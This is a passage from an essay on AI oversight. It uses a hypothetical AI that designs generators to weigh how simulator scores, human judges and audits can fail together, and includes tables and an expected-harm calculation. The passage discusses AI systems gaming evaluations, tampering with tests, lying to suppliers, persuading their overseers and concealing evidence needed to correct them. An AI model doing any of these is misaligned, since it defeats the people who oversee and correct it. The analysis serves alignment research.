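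It also becomes impractical when the company needs very high reliability. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need. Engineers would need to test about 30,000 faulty designs without a single joint miss to show with 95% confidence that two checks together miss fewer than one fault in 10,000.

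The company can still choose checks that are likely to fail differently. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a less reliable safety method over a more reliable one that shares its failures with existing methods. Suppose a bench test misses 40% of gamed designs, but its errors are independent of the reviewers'. The reviewers and the bench test together would miss 12%, compared with 15% for the reviewers and the more accurate second simulator. For the magnet, the most useful addition might be a rig that loads the steel thousands of times, because it measures something the reviewers and the simulator tend to miss.

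### Four ways to train the generator designer

The table compares four ways of training the AI system. It assumes that the company can afford all the prototypes needed for the scheme that uses only physical outcomes.

| Training scheme | What training reinforces | What the system can exploit | How a fault comes to light | How bad an undetected fault could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical outcomes only | Anything that raises the measured result | Gaps in the test, the meters and the people who run it | The test fails, or a machine fails in use | The system may have learned to tamper with tests or mislead people |
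| Simulator scores | Anything that raises the computed score | Missing physics and the files that hold the score | Someone builds the design | Every machine may have the same defect |
| Approval by judges | Proposals that look good to the judges | Gaps in the judges' knowledge and attention | Another expert checks, or a machine fails | The system may be good at persuading the people who could stop it |
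| Simulator scores and approval, with audits | Designs that score well and look good | Faults that both the simulator and the judges miss | An audit happens to test for the fault | The company may sell many defective machines because every check approved them |

Whether the mixture is safer than training on outcomes depends on which version of outcome training it replaces. A company that built 100,000 generators would catch many faults that a simulator leaves out. For example, a generator whose coil overheats as soon as it starts would get a low grade in a physical trial but a high one in a simulator that doesn't model overheating. Fatigue is a serious fault, but 100,000 month-long physical trials would probably miss it too, so replacing them with a simulator is not the reason it goes undetected.

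The real company has only twenty prototypes, too few to teach its system much about designing generators or about cheating. The scarcity therefore gives some protection against cheating, but a simulator removes that protection by supplying 100,000 grades.

### Faulty machines and deceptive systems

The table includes two kinds of harm. A machine may not work, or the AI system may have learned to deceive people or seek influence. In an essay on using AI to automate alignment research, Carlsmith similarly separates systems that produce bad work without scheming, for example because they game their evaluations, from systems that sabotage the work on purpose. Carlsmith also points out that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work, but may find it harder to get such evidence about an AI system.

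A training scheme can make deception less likely but faults in the machines more likely, or the reverse. With approval under MONA, training no longer rewards a lie to a steel supplier for speeding up the project, but the company also loses the physical result that would have shown that a coil overheats. Using every audit to repair the simulator can reduce visible faults in the machines but increase the chance of deception that the audits can't detect.

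A simple calculation shows why it matters to keep the harms apart. Let $P_m$ be the chance that the company sells a faulty design and $P_s$ the chance that its system has learned to deceive. If $L_m$ and $L_s$ measure how bad these outcomes are, the expected harm is

$$R = P_m L_m + P_s L_s$$

Suppose switching from ample physical trials to the mixture raises $P_m$ from 2% to 10% and lowers $P_s$ from 1% to 0.5%. A faulty design counts as 1 unit of harm.

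| Harm from a deceptive system | Expected harm with physical outcomes | Expected harm with the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 16 units | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 100 units | 1.02 | 0.60 |

With these invented figures, the mixture is better only if a deceptive system is more than 16 times as bad as a faulty design. Engineers thinking mainly about broken generators and alignment researchers thinking mainly about loss of control could agree on every probability and still choose different schemes.

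### The case that total risk falls

The best argument for the change is that it can replace a hidden harm with one that is usually obvious. The owner of a generator that produces no power will notice on the first day, and engineers can then correct the simulator for every later design. But a system that has learned to mislead people may conceal the evidence needed to correct it. Accepting more faulty prototypes to get fewer deceptive systems could be a very good trade, provided that training doesn't reward early steps for later results and that overseers can tell honest work from persuasive nonsense.

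Supporters can also point out that correlated checks still help. In the example, adding reviewers lowers the share of gamed designs that get through from 20% to 15%, and the AI-written programs of Ron and colleagues failed less often when combined by voting. The gain is larger if at least one check relies on physical measurements, because an equation missing from a simulator doesn't affect a measurement. The company would also have to keep some audits out of training.

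### The case that the risk only moves

The opposing argument is that each new check removes the reward for faults it can detect, so the faults that survive are increasingly ones that no check can detect. Training on 100,000 grades exerts the same pressure whether the grades come from generators or simulators. As the company sees fewer failures, it becomes more confident and may build more machines and supervise the system less. When Kohli's judges were unanimous, they were wrong about 9% of the time, although a simple calculation would have led the company to expect almost no errors.

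Simulators, judges and audits are most likely to miss the same fault when related models design the machines, write the simulator and judge the results. It is also likely when human reviewers see a design only through the simulator's output, or when the company keeps repairing and retraining until its audits pass. In these cases, approval from all three is closer to one independent check than to three.

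Improvements in AI could strengthen this argument. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and Hossain and colleagues' results with recent models suggest the same. Human judges may not catch the mistakes these models share, because they will understand less of what the most capable systems propose.

Neither argument rules out a fault that every check misses. People will discover such a fault only when machines fail in use, so the damage depends on how many the company has sold. If fatigue breaks the magnets after five years and the company has sold 1,000 generators a year, about 5,000 of them will have the same defect. If it sold only ten a year while it waited for long-term results, about 50 will.
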